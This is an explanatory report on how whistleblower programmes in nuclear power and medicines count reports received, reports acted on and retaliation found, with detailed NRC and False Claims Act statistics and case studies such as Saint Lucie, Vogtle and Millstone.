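# Whistleblower programmes in nuclear power, medicines, aviation and finance: reports received, reports acted on, retaliation found, and what to expect for AI developers

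## What the statistics count

A whistleblower is a person, usually a current or former worker, who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone who might stop it, such as a manager, a regulator or sometimes a court. In nuclear power, medicines, aviation and finance, governments run programmes that invite workers to make these reports and forbid employers to punish them for it. Regulators publish figures on how many reports they received, how many led to action, and how often employers retaliated by dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing the worker. Legislators have recently begun to write similar rules for the companies that train the most capable AI models, but no comparable figures exist for those companies yet.

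The older figures are the natural guide to what the newer rules will produce, but they are hard to compare. Different agencies may call a report of suspected wrongdoing a tip, a disclosure, an allegation or a complaint. The bigger problem is that agencies start and stop counting at different points between a worker's first worry and a regulator's last step.

### From a concern to a published number

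Suppose a technician at a reactor notices that a colleague has signed for inspections nobody carried out. She may first tell her supervisor or the plant's employee concerns programme, an in-house channel for raising such problems. If the plant fixes the problem internally, the case usually doesn't appear in any public statistics.

If she goes instead to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees reactors and other users of radioactive material, the staff open an "allegation". The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 defines this as an assertion of impropriety or inadequacy "the validity of which has not been established". The NRC received 261 allegations that year, each typically containing one to three separate concerns.

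Screening comes next. Staff ask whether the matter falls within their remit and whether there is enough detail to check. One anonymous report in 2024, about workers' fear of speaking up at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, was too vague for the NRC to evaluate. Reports about the many smaller licensees that state governments supervise go to the state, and the NRC does not count them as allegations at all. British regulators have a further sorting job, since the government's guidance, *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, warns that ordinary complaints from the public are not all whistleblowing. (A prescribed person is a regulator to which British workers may report with legal protection.)

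A report that passes screening leads to an inquiry, which may mean a letter to the firm, an inspection or a full investigation. If the inquiry confirms a concern, the NRC calls it "substantiated". *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received*, the NRC's running list by site, counts a whole allegation as substantiated even if only one of its concerns is confirmed. If the technician was right about the signatures and wrong about two other things, her report still counts.

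A confirmed report does not always lead to action. The NRC publishes six running counts, with separate counts for "substantiated" and "substantiated with regulatory response", which covers steps such as violations and orders. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, sorts closed cases in its yearly table by what it did about them, not by whether the report was confirmed. According to the FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026), 5% of the 1,252 cases it closed led to "significant action", such as enforcement or restrictions on a firm's permissions. Another 37% led to lesser steps, such as a visit or a request for information. In 53%, the report "informed our work" but the FCA took no direct action. The success rate for these cases could therefore be accurately given as 5%, 42% or 95% (the last is a calculation), depending on which outcomes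 count as success.

### Retaliation runs on a second path

If the plant then dismisses the technician and she claims it did so because of her report, her claim is a retaliation complaint, which is handled separately from the report about the inspections.

In the United States, many such complaints go to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. According to OSHA's *What to Expect During a Whistleblower Investigation*, staff interview the worker and then investigate if the complaint makes a prima facie showing, meaning facts that, if true, would support an inference of retaliation. Those facts must indicate that she did something the law protects, that the employer knew or suspected it, that the employer then acted against her, and that what she did contributed to the employer's action. She does not have to show that she was right about the inspections.

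If the complaint passes, an investigator who represents neither side asks the employer for a written defence and gives each party a chance to rebut the other. The parties may settle at any point. Otherwise OSHA either dismisses the complaint or issues a merit finding, meaning it has reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the law. Under most of the statutes that OSHA administers, either party can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers the case afresh. *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes further appeals to an appeal board and the federal courts. Some statutes also let a worker move the case to a federal court if 180 or 210 days pass without a final order. The general workplace safety law provides no administrative hearing, and the Labor Department has to sue the employer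 itself if the parties do not settle.

The NRC also takes retaliation claims, which it calls "discrimination", and includes them in its allegation total. One dismissal can therefore appear in both the NRC's figures and those of the Labor Department, whose remedies include reinstatement and back pay. Retaliation claims were the largest single category of reactor concerns in 2024, unless the several kinds of deliberate rule-breaking are combined.

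### Four kinds of programme

The FCA and the NRC both take reports from workers and decide what to do about them, but neither pays workers for reporting. The natural measure of such a programme is the share of reports that the regulator confirms or acts on.

Programmes that pay rewards tend to measure success differently, by awards, which is a much narrower measure than useful reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets, pays people who volunteer original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A tip that leads to a $900,000 penalty therefore earns nothing under the basic rule. An award does not guarantee a payment either. In September 2025 the SEC granted one to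 a person whose information had saved its staff considerable time, but paid nothing because it had not yet collected any of the sanctions. Qui tam suits, in which a private person sues on the US government's behalf and keeps a share of the money recovered, are also a form of paid reward, but they begin in court.

OSHA's programme legally protects workers against retaliation. It can restore a job or wages, but it does not decide whether the original report was correct, so a low rate of merit findings is not evidence that workers raise false alarms.

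Confidential safety reporting, best known from aviation, works differently from the other programmes. Staff collect accounts of errors and hazards, often from the people who made the errors, remove the names and look for patterns. The purpose is to learn about a hazard before it causes an accident, and people who report their own errors usually get some protection from punishment. A success rate per report makes little sense for such a scheme, because forty useful accounts of the same confusing runway sign may lead to only one new sign.

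An industry can have several of these kinds of programme at once. The difference matters for forecasting because a rate from one kind is almost no help in predicting the rate for another.

### Why the ratios mislead

The first problem is that the statistics count different units. In 2025/26 the FCA received 1,375 reports containing 4,375 allegations. *FCA Reports 209 Consumer Duty Allegations Among 2,684 Whistleblowing Claims* (Sikder, 2025) gives 1,131 reports and 2,684 allegations for the year before. Reports rose by 22% and allegations by 63% (the second figure is a calculation). NRC staff switch units within their 2024 report. The summary describes a five-year average of 22% as the share of reactor *concerns* they substantiated, while the main text gives the yearly figures, 18% to 26%, as shares of reactor *allegations*.

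Outside summaries of these statistics add to the confusion. *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results*, by the law firm Phillips & Cohen, gives 53,753 "whistleblower tips, complaints, and referrals" for a year in which the SEC counted about 27,000 whistleblower tips. Dividing awards by the larger number roughly halves the award rate. About 12,000 of the 27,000 tips came from two people.

Not every report comes from a whistleblower in the ordinary sense. In the NRC's 2024 figures, 48% of the concerns about deliberate or careless rule-breaking came from the companies themselves, through managers acting in their official capacity. The NRC also notes that one regulatory action may correspond to several allegations about the same matter, so the number of allegations that led to action can be higher than the number of actions.

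Regulators often act on reports received in earlier years, so a regulator that clears a backlog will appear to have become more effective. The FCA took 908 direct actions in 2024/25 (Sikder), equal to 80% of the reports it received that year, and 523 in 2025/26, or 38%. (Both percentages are this report's calculations.) The FCA worked through a backlog in 2024/25 and closed 511 more cases than in 2025/26. As a share of closed cases, actions fell less, from about 52% to 42%, assuming that the 908 actions, like the 523, all belong to cases closed in their year.

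Figures for shorter periods are even less reliable because they rest on so few cases. The share of closed cases that led to significant action rose from 3% (9 cases) in the last quarter of 2025 to 9% (23 cases) in the next, according to the FCA's *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2025 Q4* and *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q1*.

Open cases, by contrast, make substantiation rates look too low. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had substantiated none of the retaliation claims it received in 2024. That count is accurate but nearly useless as a rate, because most of the claims that warranted investigation were still open. A new programme will have this problem most severely in its first year, when hardly any cases have had time to finish.

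The GAO found that OSHA let its regional offices turn away certain retaliation complaints without entering them in the national database, so success rates based on recorded cases leave them out. In the five regions the GAO visited, staff screened out about 590 complaints in fiscal 2007 and investigated and closed 861. Two regions turned away more complaints than they investigated, while another turned away only two, which suggests that whether a complaint was recorded depended as much on the local office as on the complaint itself.

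The last difficulty is what counts as success. *The Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* require British regulators to publish the number of reports on which they decided to take "further action", and the government's guidance describes further work as anything from a single follow-up call to a large investigation. HMRC, the British tax authority, lists 4,306 of 11,646 disclosures in 2024/25 as requiring further action, but the figure alone does not show how much action that involved. Settlements make the outcomes of retaliation complaints similarly hard to interpret. OSHA's table for fiscal 2023 groups 868 settlements with 23 merit findings as a "Positive Outcome for Complainant".

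BIS, the British government department that prepared the reporting duty, wrote that many whistleblowers believe little is done about the concerns they raise. It wanted yearly figures to improve confidence. That aim is reasonable, but it also gives a regulator some reason to prefer the generous definition.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a regulator receives 1,000 reports in a year. Its staff set aside 350 because they are duplicates, too vague or outside its remit, and file another 250 for future reference. They follow up the remaining 400 with a call, a letter or a visit. By the time of the annual report, they have confirmed 200 of those at least in part, failed to confirm 120, and still have 80 open. Of the confirmed reports, 20 have ended in a penalty.

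| What "success" means | Reports | Share of 1,000 received |
|---|---:|---:|
| The firm paid a penalty | 20 | 2% |
| The regulator confirmed at least part of the report | 200 | 20% |
| The regulator took any step beyond filing it | 400 | 40% |

None of the rows involves cheating. Changing the denominator changes the rates again. The regulator confirmed 62.5% of the 320 finished inquiries.

Growth in the number of reports also distorts the rate. Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports in its first year and 2,000 in its second, and 2% of the first year's reports lead to penalties, each a little over a year after the report. The first annual report shows no penalties. The second shows 20 penalties beside 2,000 reports, a rate of 1% instead of 2%. Following each year's reports until they close avoids this error. The NRC's site lists come closer to this than most, because they sort substantiated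 allegations by the year in which the agency received them.

### The reports that nobody makes

Even an accurate confirmation rate describes only the reports that a regulator receives. Take two hypothetical industries with 100 frauds each. In the first, workers report 10 frauds and raise no false alarms, so the regulator confirms every report. In the second, workers report 60 frauds and raise 60 false alarms, so the regulator confirms half. The second programme has the lower confirmation rate but uncovers 60% of the fraud, compared with 10% in the first. A regulator can't calculate those shares because it doesn't know the total number of frauds.

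For the same reason, a rise in reports can mean different things. The FCA took its 22% increase as a sign of the public's continued trust. The NRC treats an unusual number of reports from one plant as a possible sign of a chilled work environment, in which a group of workers feels discouraged from raising safety concerns with the employer and may go to the regulator instead. Both interpretations are plausible, and the count alone is not enough to tell which is right.

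The NRC can find out by asking people at the plant. Between 2023 and 2024, reports from people on site rose from 4 to 20 at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida and from 3 to 11 at Quad Cities. At Saint Lucie, inspectors spoke to about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their own chain of command. At Quad Cities, inspectors heard from 179 people and judged the environment for raising concerns adequate.

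Plants with few reports are harder to assess, because a low count does not trigger such a visit under the NRC's screening formula. The agency lists one on-site report from the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire for 2020 to 2024. Workers there may have had little to report, or they may have kept quiet about problems. To find out which, somebody would have to interview the workers who never called.

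## Nuclear power, 1978 to 2026

In 1978 Congress added an employee protection provision to the Energy Reorganization Act, the 1974 law that created the NRC. The provision forbade nuclear employers to dismiss or punish workers for taking safety concerns to the government, and it let workers complain to the Labor Department about retaliation. In 1992 Congress extended the deadline for complaints from 30 days to 180 and made explicit that the provision also covered concerns raised with the employer. The NRC's employee protection rules are based on the same provision, now section 211 of the Act.

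A dismissed technician can take her case to the NRC as well as the Labor Department. The NRC can't give her job back, but it can penalise the plant, because punishing one worker may discourage others from raising concerns about the reactor. Retaliation cases that reach the investigation stage go to the NRC's Office of Investigations. According to the NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2020*, the agency created the office in 1982 and staffed it with experienced federal criminal investigators.

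### The 1993 study and the Millstone affair

It is hard to establish how often the NRC pursued these cases in the early years. The figures usually quoted come from a 1993 study by the agency's inspector general, which found that the NRC investigated 44 of 609 retaliation complaints and took seven enforcement actions. That is 7% investigated and about one enforcement action per 87 complaints (both calculations). These figures mostly circulate second-hand and deserve less weight than the agency's later published counts. In January 1994, an NRC review team recommended that one senior official oversee the handling of allegations across the agency. An official called the Agency Allegation Advisor now prepares the yearly trends reports.

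The Millstone case embarrassed the NRC more than any other. George Galatis, an engineer at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut run by Northeast Utilities, found in 1992 that the plant routinely moved the whole core of Unit 1 into the spent fuel pool at once during refuelling. The plant's safety analysis assumed that only part of the core would normally go there. Galatis pressed his managers about it for a long time before he went to the NRC, whose staff already knew of the practice. *Time* magazine put him on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three reactors had shut down.

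In May 1996 the NRC published a policy statement that asked every nuclear employer to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", where workers feel free to raise concerns with their employer or the regulator. In October it ordered Northeast Utilities to bring in an outside organisation to oversee how Millstone handled its employees' concerns. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never did.

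After Millstone, the NRC paid far more attention to workplace climate as a separate question from whether an employer had retaliated against a particular person. At Saint Lucie in 2024, it reached opposite conclusions on the two questions.

### Reports received and confirmed

The NRC's *Allegations Annual Reports* page goes back to fiscal 1999. Recent counts come from the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2023*. In the table, "Materials" covers holders of radioactive material other than reactors, such as fuel factories, hospitals and users of industrial gauges. The totals are sums of the counts.

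| Year | Reactor allegations | Materials allegations | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 153 | 50 | 203 |
| 2020 | 125 | 46 | 171 |
| 2021 | 164 | 73 | 237 |
| 2022 | 171 | 63 | 234 |
| 2023 | 182 | 88 | 270 |

A year later the NRC put the total at 268 allegations for 2023 and 261 for 2024. Reactor allegations held steady in 2024, and materials allegations fell by about 9%.

Over the five years to 2024, the NRC substantiated on average about 22% of reactor concerns and 47% of materials concerns. The materials rate peaked at 56% in 2023 and fell to 39% in 2024, with some concerns still open. The gap between reactors and materials is probably partly due to differences in who reports and what they report. Many materials allegations concern radioactive consumer products, such as gunsights, sold online. An inspector can check a web listing quickly, but finding out whether a shift supervisor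 pressured an operator takes interviews.

The materials figures also exclude allegations received by state regulators, which oversee many of the materials users in 39 states. The 13 state programmes that the NRC and its partners reviewed in 2024 had together received 182 allegations in a year, more than double the NRC's own materials count of about 80 (calculated from the 9% fall).

The latest trends report on the NRC's list covers 2024. Newer figures are in tables by site, which staff update monthly, according to the NRC's *Statistics on Allegations*. The next table adds up the rows for operating reactors in the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) and in the matching NRC table of substantiated allegations, both to May 2026, so all its figures are calculations.

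| Year received | Allegations from outside the NRC | Substantiated at least in part | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 169 | 30 | 18% |
| 2023 | 194 | 50 | 26% |
| 2024 | 167 | 23 | 14% |
| 2025 | 138 | 24 | 17% |

The site rows don't add up to the agency's national count (194 against 182 for reactors in 2023), so they are better for following a trend than for exact totals. The last two shares may still rise, because some allegations are still open. The entries in the NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* (2026) add up to about 80 operating-reactor allegations under evaluation at the end of June 2026, though many of them must be recent.

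Reports fell by 29 between 2024 and 2025, mostly at two plants. Saint Lucie accounts for 18 of the drop and Quad Cities for another eight, while the total for all other sites went from 135 to 132. The June 2026 edition of the NRC table shows about 69 reports for the first half of the year, half the 2025 figure (both figures are sums).

The same NRC tables don't give a safe estimate of how often the agency acted on the reports it confirmed, because they contradict each other. The November 2024 edition of the NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* (2024) lists about 32 operating-reactor cases since 2020 (the sum of its entries) that led to violations, findings, orders or formal letters. A June 2026 edition lists three since 2022. River Bend, a plant in Louisiana, drops from seven cases to none, and leaving out 2020 and 2021 doesn't explain a drop that large. Another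 NRC table for June 2026 has the same heading, but its figures closely match the counts of substantiated allegations, so it is apparently mislabelled.

### Retaliation concerns, step by step

The record for retaliation looks quite different. Of every 100 reactor retaliation concerns that the NRC received in 2024, 41 made a prima facie showing, against 39 in 2023. The other 59 went no further. By 30 April 2025 the agency had closed about 11 of the 41, and in about nine of those 11 the worker had withdrawn after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation. Some 30 were still open. The NRC had substantiated none. (The numbers after the first step are calculations from the agency's percentages.)

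A worker may withdraw a claim because it was weak, because she has found another job, or because she does not want to spend a year as a witness against her former employer. The published percentages do not distinguish these reasons.

Before investigating a concern that passes the prima facie test, the NRC can offer the worker and the employer a neutral mediator, and either side may leave mediation at any time. The agency made 18 offers in 2024, and eight led to mediation. One of the eight settled, and that case came from an allegation received before 2024. Two were still open in April 2025, so five presumably ended without a settlement. For concerns raised in 2023, the NRC counted seven mediations, of which two settled, one was continuing and four failed. After the four failures, one worker withdrew, one claim turned out not to meet the prima facie test, and two claims went on to investigation.

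In both years, a smaller share of mediated cases settled than in the past, when half or more did. With seven or eight cases a year, a couple of employers refusing to settle could account for the difference. More importantly, settlement keeps even very strong claims out of the substantiated count, because once the parties settle, the NRC neither investigates the alleged retaliation nor penalises the employer for it.

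Cases that neither settle nor drop out go to the Office of Investigations. It opened 185 retaliation investigations from fiscal 2015 to 2019 and closed 159 of them in that period. It substantiated five of the 159, or 3%: four of the 99 cases at operating reactors, one of the 45 at reactors under construction, and none of the 15 materials cases. Staff closed another 18 administratively, because there was no violation of NRC rules or the worker withdrew.

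The same office did far better with other kinds of wrongdoing. The table uses NRC figures for the same five years. For false statements, the totals and percentages combine the three types of licensee.

| Subject of investigation | Closed | Substantiated | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retaliation | 159 | 5 | 3% |
| False or incomplete information | 98 | 50 | 51% |
| Breaches of licence conditions or the Atomic Energy Act | 128 | 60 | 47% |

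One possible explanation is that most retaliation claims are wrong, but there are at least three others. First, retaliation is harder to prove than falsification, because investigators have to establish why a manager did something instead of examining a document. They also look for a wilful violation, meaning anything from deliberate intent to careless disregard. Second, mediation may already have removed the claims that employers least wanted investigated. Third, companies often report suspected falsification, sometimes while their own inquiry is under way, so investigators already have some information when they start. The published figures can't show how much each of these matters. The 3% figure is not a measure of the share of nuclear whistleblowers whose employers retaliated.

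In fiscal 2020 the office substantiated three of the 23 retaliation cases it closed. Over the six years to fiscal 2020 it substantiated eight of 182, or about 4% (a calculation). One of the three 2020 cases began at the Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute, which ran a small research reactor. A senior reactor operator there had objected that several security officers could enter the reactor area without restriction, contrary to the security plan. As evidence, he photographed unattended keys in a security manager's office. Someone confronted him within minutes, and the institute suspended him for two days without pay. Investigators concluded that his safety concern was part of the reason for the suspension, but that managers had acted out of ignorance of the NRC's rules and not deliberately. The institute agreed to commitments in mediation.

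The other two cases involved former managers at the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants, both run by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company. The NRC imposed a civil penalty of $606,942 for these two cases. In both, corporate licensing executives had retaliated against managers who dealt with regulation, so managers need protection as well as technicians on the shop floor.

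The NRC's Office of Investigations opened 46 retaliation cases in fiscal 2016, ten in 2020 and 23 in 2025, according to its reports for 2020 and its *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. It closed 25 in 2025, but that year's report does not give the number substantiated, which the 2020 edition did. None of the five significant investigations described in the 2025 report concerned retaliation.

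Judging by the newer figures and those from 1993, the reforms seem to have made it easier to get an investigation or mediation, but not to have made findings of retaliation common. A worker whose concern passes the first test can now expect to be offered either an investigation or mediation. Five confirmed cases in five years is a small number for an industry that the NRC estimates directly employs about 100,000 people.

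### How many reports a plant produces

The median American reactor site had three allegations from onsite sources in 2024, according to the NRC. Onsite sources are current or former employees and contractors, plus anonymous callers, whom the agency assumes work at the site. The site counts in the NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* (2026) add up to 159 for 2024 and 133 for 2025, an average of 2.9 and 2.4 per listed site. The 2024 total is roughly 1.6 allegations per 1,000 workers, based on an NRC workforce estimate from fiscal 2020.

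The NRC chooses plants for closer review by comparing their onsite allegations with the median, using a higher threshold for larger sites. A site with one reactor, or with fewer than 800 people, qualifies if its allegations exceed 2.25 times the median. The multiple is 3 for sites with two reactors or 800 to 1,000 people, and 4.5 for sites with three reactors or more than 1,000 people. With a median of three, a small site therefore qualifies at seven allegations, a medium one at ten and a large one at 14.

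Which sites qualify under the rule depends on how the agency calculates the median. The 2024 median is three only if the nine sites with no onsite reports are left out. Including them lowers it to two. The thresholds would then have dropped to five, seven and ten, and, judging by their numbers of reactors, Columbia, Davis-Besse, Fermi, Harris and Sequoyah would have qualified alongside Saint Lucie and Quad Cities. These results are this report's own calculations.

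### Saint Lucie: a chilled department and no confirmed retaliation

Saint Lucie received between two and five onsite reports a year from 2020 to 2023, then 20 in 2024. Licensee employees made about three-quarters of the 20, and contractors made most of the rest. Workers raised ten concerns about a chilling effect, six about retaliation and five about the corrective action programme, the system in which a plant records and fixes its own problems.

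In an inspection that ended in June 2024, inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. They concluded that these staff felt free to raise concerns, although most were hesitant to take nuclear safety concerns to the in-house employee concerns programme. Only a separate evaluation of operations, the department that runs the reactors, showed how senior managers had made staff there reluctant to raise concerns.

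The NRC closed all six retaliation concerns, three of which involved operations, as unsubstantiated. This can be consistent with the finding about the department, because managers can make people afraid to speak by how they react in meetings, without dismissing or demoting anybody, while the prima facie test requires an adverse action against a particular person. Two of the six workers decided not to pursue their concerns. The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* (2026), which lists only concerns with a prima facie showing, has no row for Saint Lucie from 2022 onwards. Most likely, none of the six reached a full investigation, so "unsubstantiated" here probably means that more of the concerns were left untested than were disproved.

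Anyone who judged Saint Lucie by its count of confirmed retaliation, which is zero, would have called it healthy.

The company's employee concerns programme also missed part of this. Like the NRC, it recorded more concerns from operations, but it received no retaliation concerns in a year when workers took six to the regulator. The NRC did not use its most formal instrument, a "chilling effect letter", which it typically sends when it concludes that a workplace is chilled and needs correction. It sent none to any plant in 2023 or 2024. Instead, it relied on the company's corrective actions and on follow-up inspections, including one in March 2025 in which inspectors spoke to 29 people and found no new problems.

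Outside sources made a total of 21 allegations about the Saint Lucie plant in 2024. Seven have proved at least partly right, more than at any other operating plant that year. That is 33%, compared with 11% for all other operating reactors combined (calculations from the site tables).

### Vogtle: a construction site with many reports

The largest counts in recent years came from Vogtle, in Georgia, where contractors spent more than a decade building two new reactors, Units 3 and 4, beside two older ones. Onsite reports about the new units numbered 13 in 2019, 24 in 2020, 38 in 2021 and 28 in 2022. In 2021 the project accounted for nearly a quarter of all reactor allegations in the country (a calculation). The count fell to five in 2023 and four in 2024. According to the NRC, Unit 3 began operations in August 2022 and Unit 4 in July 2023.

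Headcount explains some of this. The NRC notes that sites with big engineering projects typically generate more allegations, and a reactor under construction employs thousands of people, many of them on short contracts with firms that will soon leave. The size rule handles such a site poorly because its top band covers every site with 1,000 people or more. With the median at three, Vogtle's new units would have exceeded even the highest threshold in 2020, 2021 and 2022.

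Reports about the new units were substantiated well above the national average rate for reactors. A November 2024 edition of the NRC table lists 8, 12 and 8 substantiated allegations for 2020 to 2022, or about 31% of the onsite reports in those years (a calculation). Workers also made a prima facie showing of retaliation 7, 9 and 10 times in those years, according to the corresponding NRC table. No later figures show how many of those claims investigators upheld. For reactors under construction in fiscal 2015 to 2019, they upheld one in 45, as already mentioned.

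Vogtle's counts were high for four years and fell as construction ended. The count at Saint Lucie, an ordinary plant, jumped for a single year. Saint Lucie may well have had the higher count per worker in 2024, but the NRC does not publish workforce figures beside its counts, so the two totals can't be compared properly.

### More danger or more trust?

The rise in reports since 2020 could mean that American reactors have become more dangerous or that workers trust the NRC more. The agency leans towards the second explanation in its general conclusions, where it describes workers as overall willing to raise concerns, but its screening rule treats more reports as a possible sign of more danger.

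Even without the onsite reports about the new Vogtle units, reactor allegations rose from 101 in 2020 to 177 in 2023 (a calculation). Including those reports makes the rise look much smaller. Starting from 2020, a pandemic year, makes the rise look larger, but the increase continued after that.

The NRC singled out six plants for review in 2023 and 2024, and these provide a more direct test. Its inspectors interviewed workers at all six. The counts below cover allegations from all outside sources, as listed by May 2026.

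| Plant and year | Allegations | Substantiated at least in part | What inspectors or the company concluded |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Columbia, 2023 | 13 | 4 | Operations chilled |
| River Bend, 2023 | 10 | 8 | A contractor's group chilled |
| Saint Lucie, 2024 | 21 | 7 | Operations chilled |
| Turkey Point, 2023 | 10 | 1 | Healthy |
| Watts Bar, 2023 | 12 | 3 | Healthy |
| Quad Cities, 2024 | 11 | 0 | Adequate |

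In three of the six cases with a high count of allegations, there was a chilled work group. At Columbia, in Washington state, operations staff feared that senior managers might retaliate if they disliked a concern, how it was expressed or the channel used to raise it. Turkey Point, in Florida, had four allegations of a chilled environment and six of retaliation, but the company and the NRC both concluded that the health physics department, which protects workers from radiation, had a healthy work environment. The company ran an anonymous survey and interviewed 97% of the department, and NRC inspectors held their own interviews.

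The share of allegations substantiated distinguishes the two groups of plants fairly well, but the number of allegations does not. The share was 43% at the three plants with a chilled group and 12% at the other three (calculations). Part of that difference is circular, because the substantiated allegations include complaints about the chilled environment itself, three of them at River Bend. Several of River Bend's other substantiated allegations were about one issue, the company's failure to end site access for a small group of workers who had moved between contractors. The comparison also covers only six plants. Even so, a regulator who sees a jump in reports would learn more from checking the first dozen quickly than from watching the total.

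Nationally, the NRC substantiated its highest share of reactor allegations in 2023, when reports also peaked. This is evidence that the extra reports were not mainly trivial complaints, which should have lowered the share. It does not show whether plants became more dangerous. The share could have risen because plants had more real problems, or because workers trusted the NRC more and reported problems they would once have kept to themselves.

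A fall in reports is no easier to interpret. The NRC received 20 onsite reports from Saint Lucie in 2024 and two in 2025. The follow-up interviews suggest that managers changed and operators went back to raising problems inside the plant, but reports would also have fallen if operators had given up on the NRC.

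## Medicines and fraud suits, 1986 to 2026

Drug-company employees, like workers at American reactors, can take their concerns to a regulator that can send in inspectors. They can also bring a qui tam suit against their employer under the False Claims Act and keep a share of whatever the government recovers. Far more figures exist for these suits than for reports to the medicines regulator, but they are counts of lawsuits and dollars, so they can't show how many warnings about medicines were correct.

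Congress passed the Act in 1863, after suppliers defrauded the Union Army, and amended it in 1986 after abuses in defence contracting. The amendments raised damages from double to triple the government's loss, raised the penalty for each false claim from $2,000 to between $5,000 and $10,000, and removed some barriers to private suits. Lawyers abbreviate the Act to FCA, which is also the abbreviation for the British financial regulator.

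The Act covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the government or causes someone else to submit one. Drug companies usually fall under the second part. Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people, and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, pay for a very large number of prescriptions. A company can cause false claims by paying doctors to prescribe its drug, promoting it for uses the programmes don't cover, or misreporting its prices. An employee who is worried only about safety has to connect that worry to money the government paid.

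### From a sealed complaint to a payment

The whistleblower, nearly always with a lawyer, files a complaint under seal in a federal court. Only the government learns of it, so investigators can work without the company's knowledge. The seal initially lasts 60 days, but the government can ask for extensions. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) puts the usual period at about two years. The court may dismiss the case if the whistleblower discusses it publicly during that time.

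The Justice Department then decides whether to join the suit. If it joins, its lawyers run the case and the whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the recovery. If it declines, she may continue alone for 25% to 30%. If false price reports cost the government $10 million, triple damages would be $30 million. A whistleblower who won the full amount would receive $4.5 million to $7.5 million if the government joined and $7.5 million to $9 million if it declined, before lawyers' fees and taxes. However, a case is much more likely to settle if the government joins it.

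### Suits filed since 1987

The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* gives yearly counts for fiscal years 1987 to 2025, which end on 30 September. In the table below, "health" means suits in which the Department of Health and Human Services was the main agency affected. The shares are calculated from these counts.

| Fiscal year | Qui tam suits | Health suits | Health share | Recovered, joined cases ($m) | Recovered, declined cases ($m) |
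|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1987 | 31 | 3 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1992 | 116 | 15 | 13% | 134 | 1 |
| 1997 | 548 | 269 | 49% | 622 | 6 |
| 2002 | 319 | 194 | 61% | 1,078 | 26 |
| 2007 | 365 | 199 | 55% | 1,253 | 160 |
| 2012 | 655 | 417 | 64% | 3,380 | 90 |
| 2017 | 682 | 495 | 73% | 2,555 | 603 |
| 2022 | 660 | 372 | 56% | 807 | 1,199 |
| 2023 | 712 | 348 | 49% | 2,029 | 500 |
| 2024 | 980 | 370 | 38% | 2,318 | 312 |
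| 2025 | 1,297 | 458 | 35% | 3,052 | 2,288 |

Most of the money in any row comes from suits filed years earlier, so dividing it by that year's suits gives a meaningless average.

From 2010 to 2023 whistleblowers filed between 576 and 757 suits a year. The number then rose by 82% in two years (a calculation). In April 2026 the Justice Department's *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* attributed much of that rise to "data miners", people or companies that search public government data for signs of fraud. They have filed more than 45% of all qui tam suits since 2024, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ launches FOCUS initiative to triage data miners filing qui tam complaints* (2026). Employees do not seem to have caused most of the rise. By the end of April the department had received over 780 suits in fiscal 2026, a pace of about 1,340 for the full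 year (a calculation).

If data miners filed 45% of the 2025 suits, everyone else filed about 713, almost the same as the total for all filers in 2023. This estimate is rough because the 45% covers a longer period than 2025, but it suggests that the number of employees going to court has barely changed. The breakdown by agency also supports this. The annual total rose by 585 between 2023 and 2025, and suits concerning neither health nor defence made up 474 of that increase. Health suits rose too, but remained below their peak of 504, reached in both 2013 and 2016.

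### How many suits succeed

The official table doesn't show how many suits the government joins. The usual figure, about 25%, comes from a 2011 Justice Department document that Dey and colleagues cite. Nobody can update that figure from the published counts.

Their own data cover 5,138 suits filed from 1994 to 2012, in all industries. Fewer than 30% were settled, which they take as a sign that most suits lacked merit or strong enough evidence. The data exclude about 2,500 other suits from the same period that were still under seal.

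A cruder estimate for health care is that 16% of whistleblower suits succeeded. Health Imaging's *Whistleblowers helped DoJ collect nearly $10B in healthcare fraud cases* summarises a study of 379 cases that the government closed from 1996 to 2005, with recoveries of $9.3 billion. Whistleblowers filed 2,382 health suits in those ten fiscal years, or about six for each case closed (both figures are calculations). The 16% is probably too low, because many of the later suits had not finished.

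Qui tam suits used to recover little money unless the government joined them. Up to fiscal 2009, cases the government declined to join brought in 3% of the money recovered through qui tam suits. Since then, they have brought in 16% (both shares calculated from the Justice Department table). In health care, declined cases brought in more than joined ones in 2022 and 2025.

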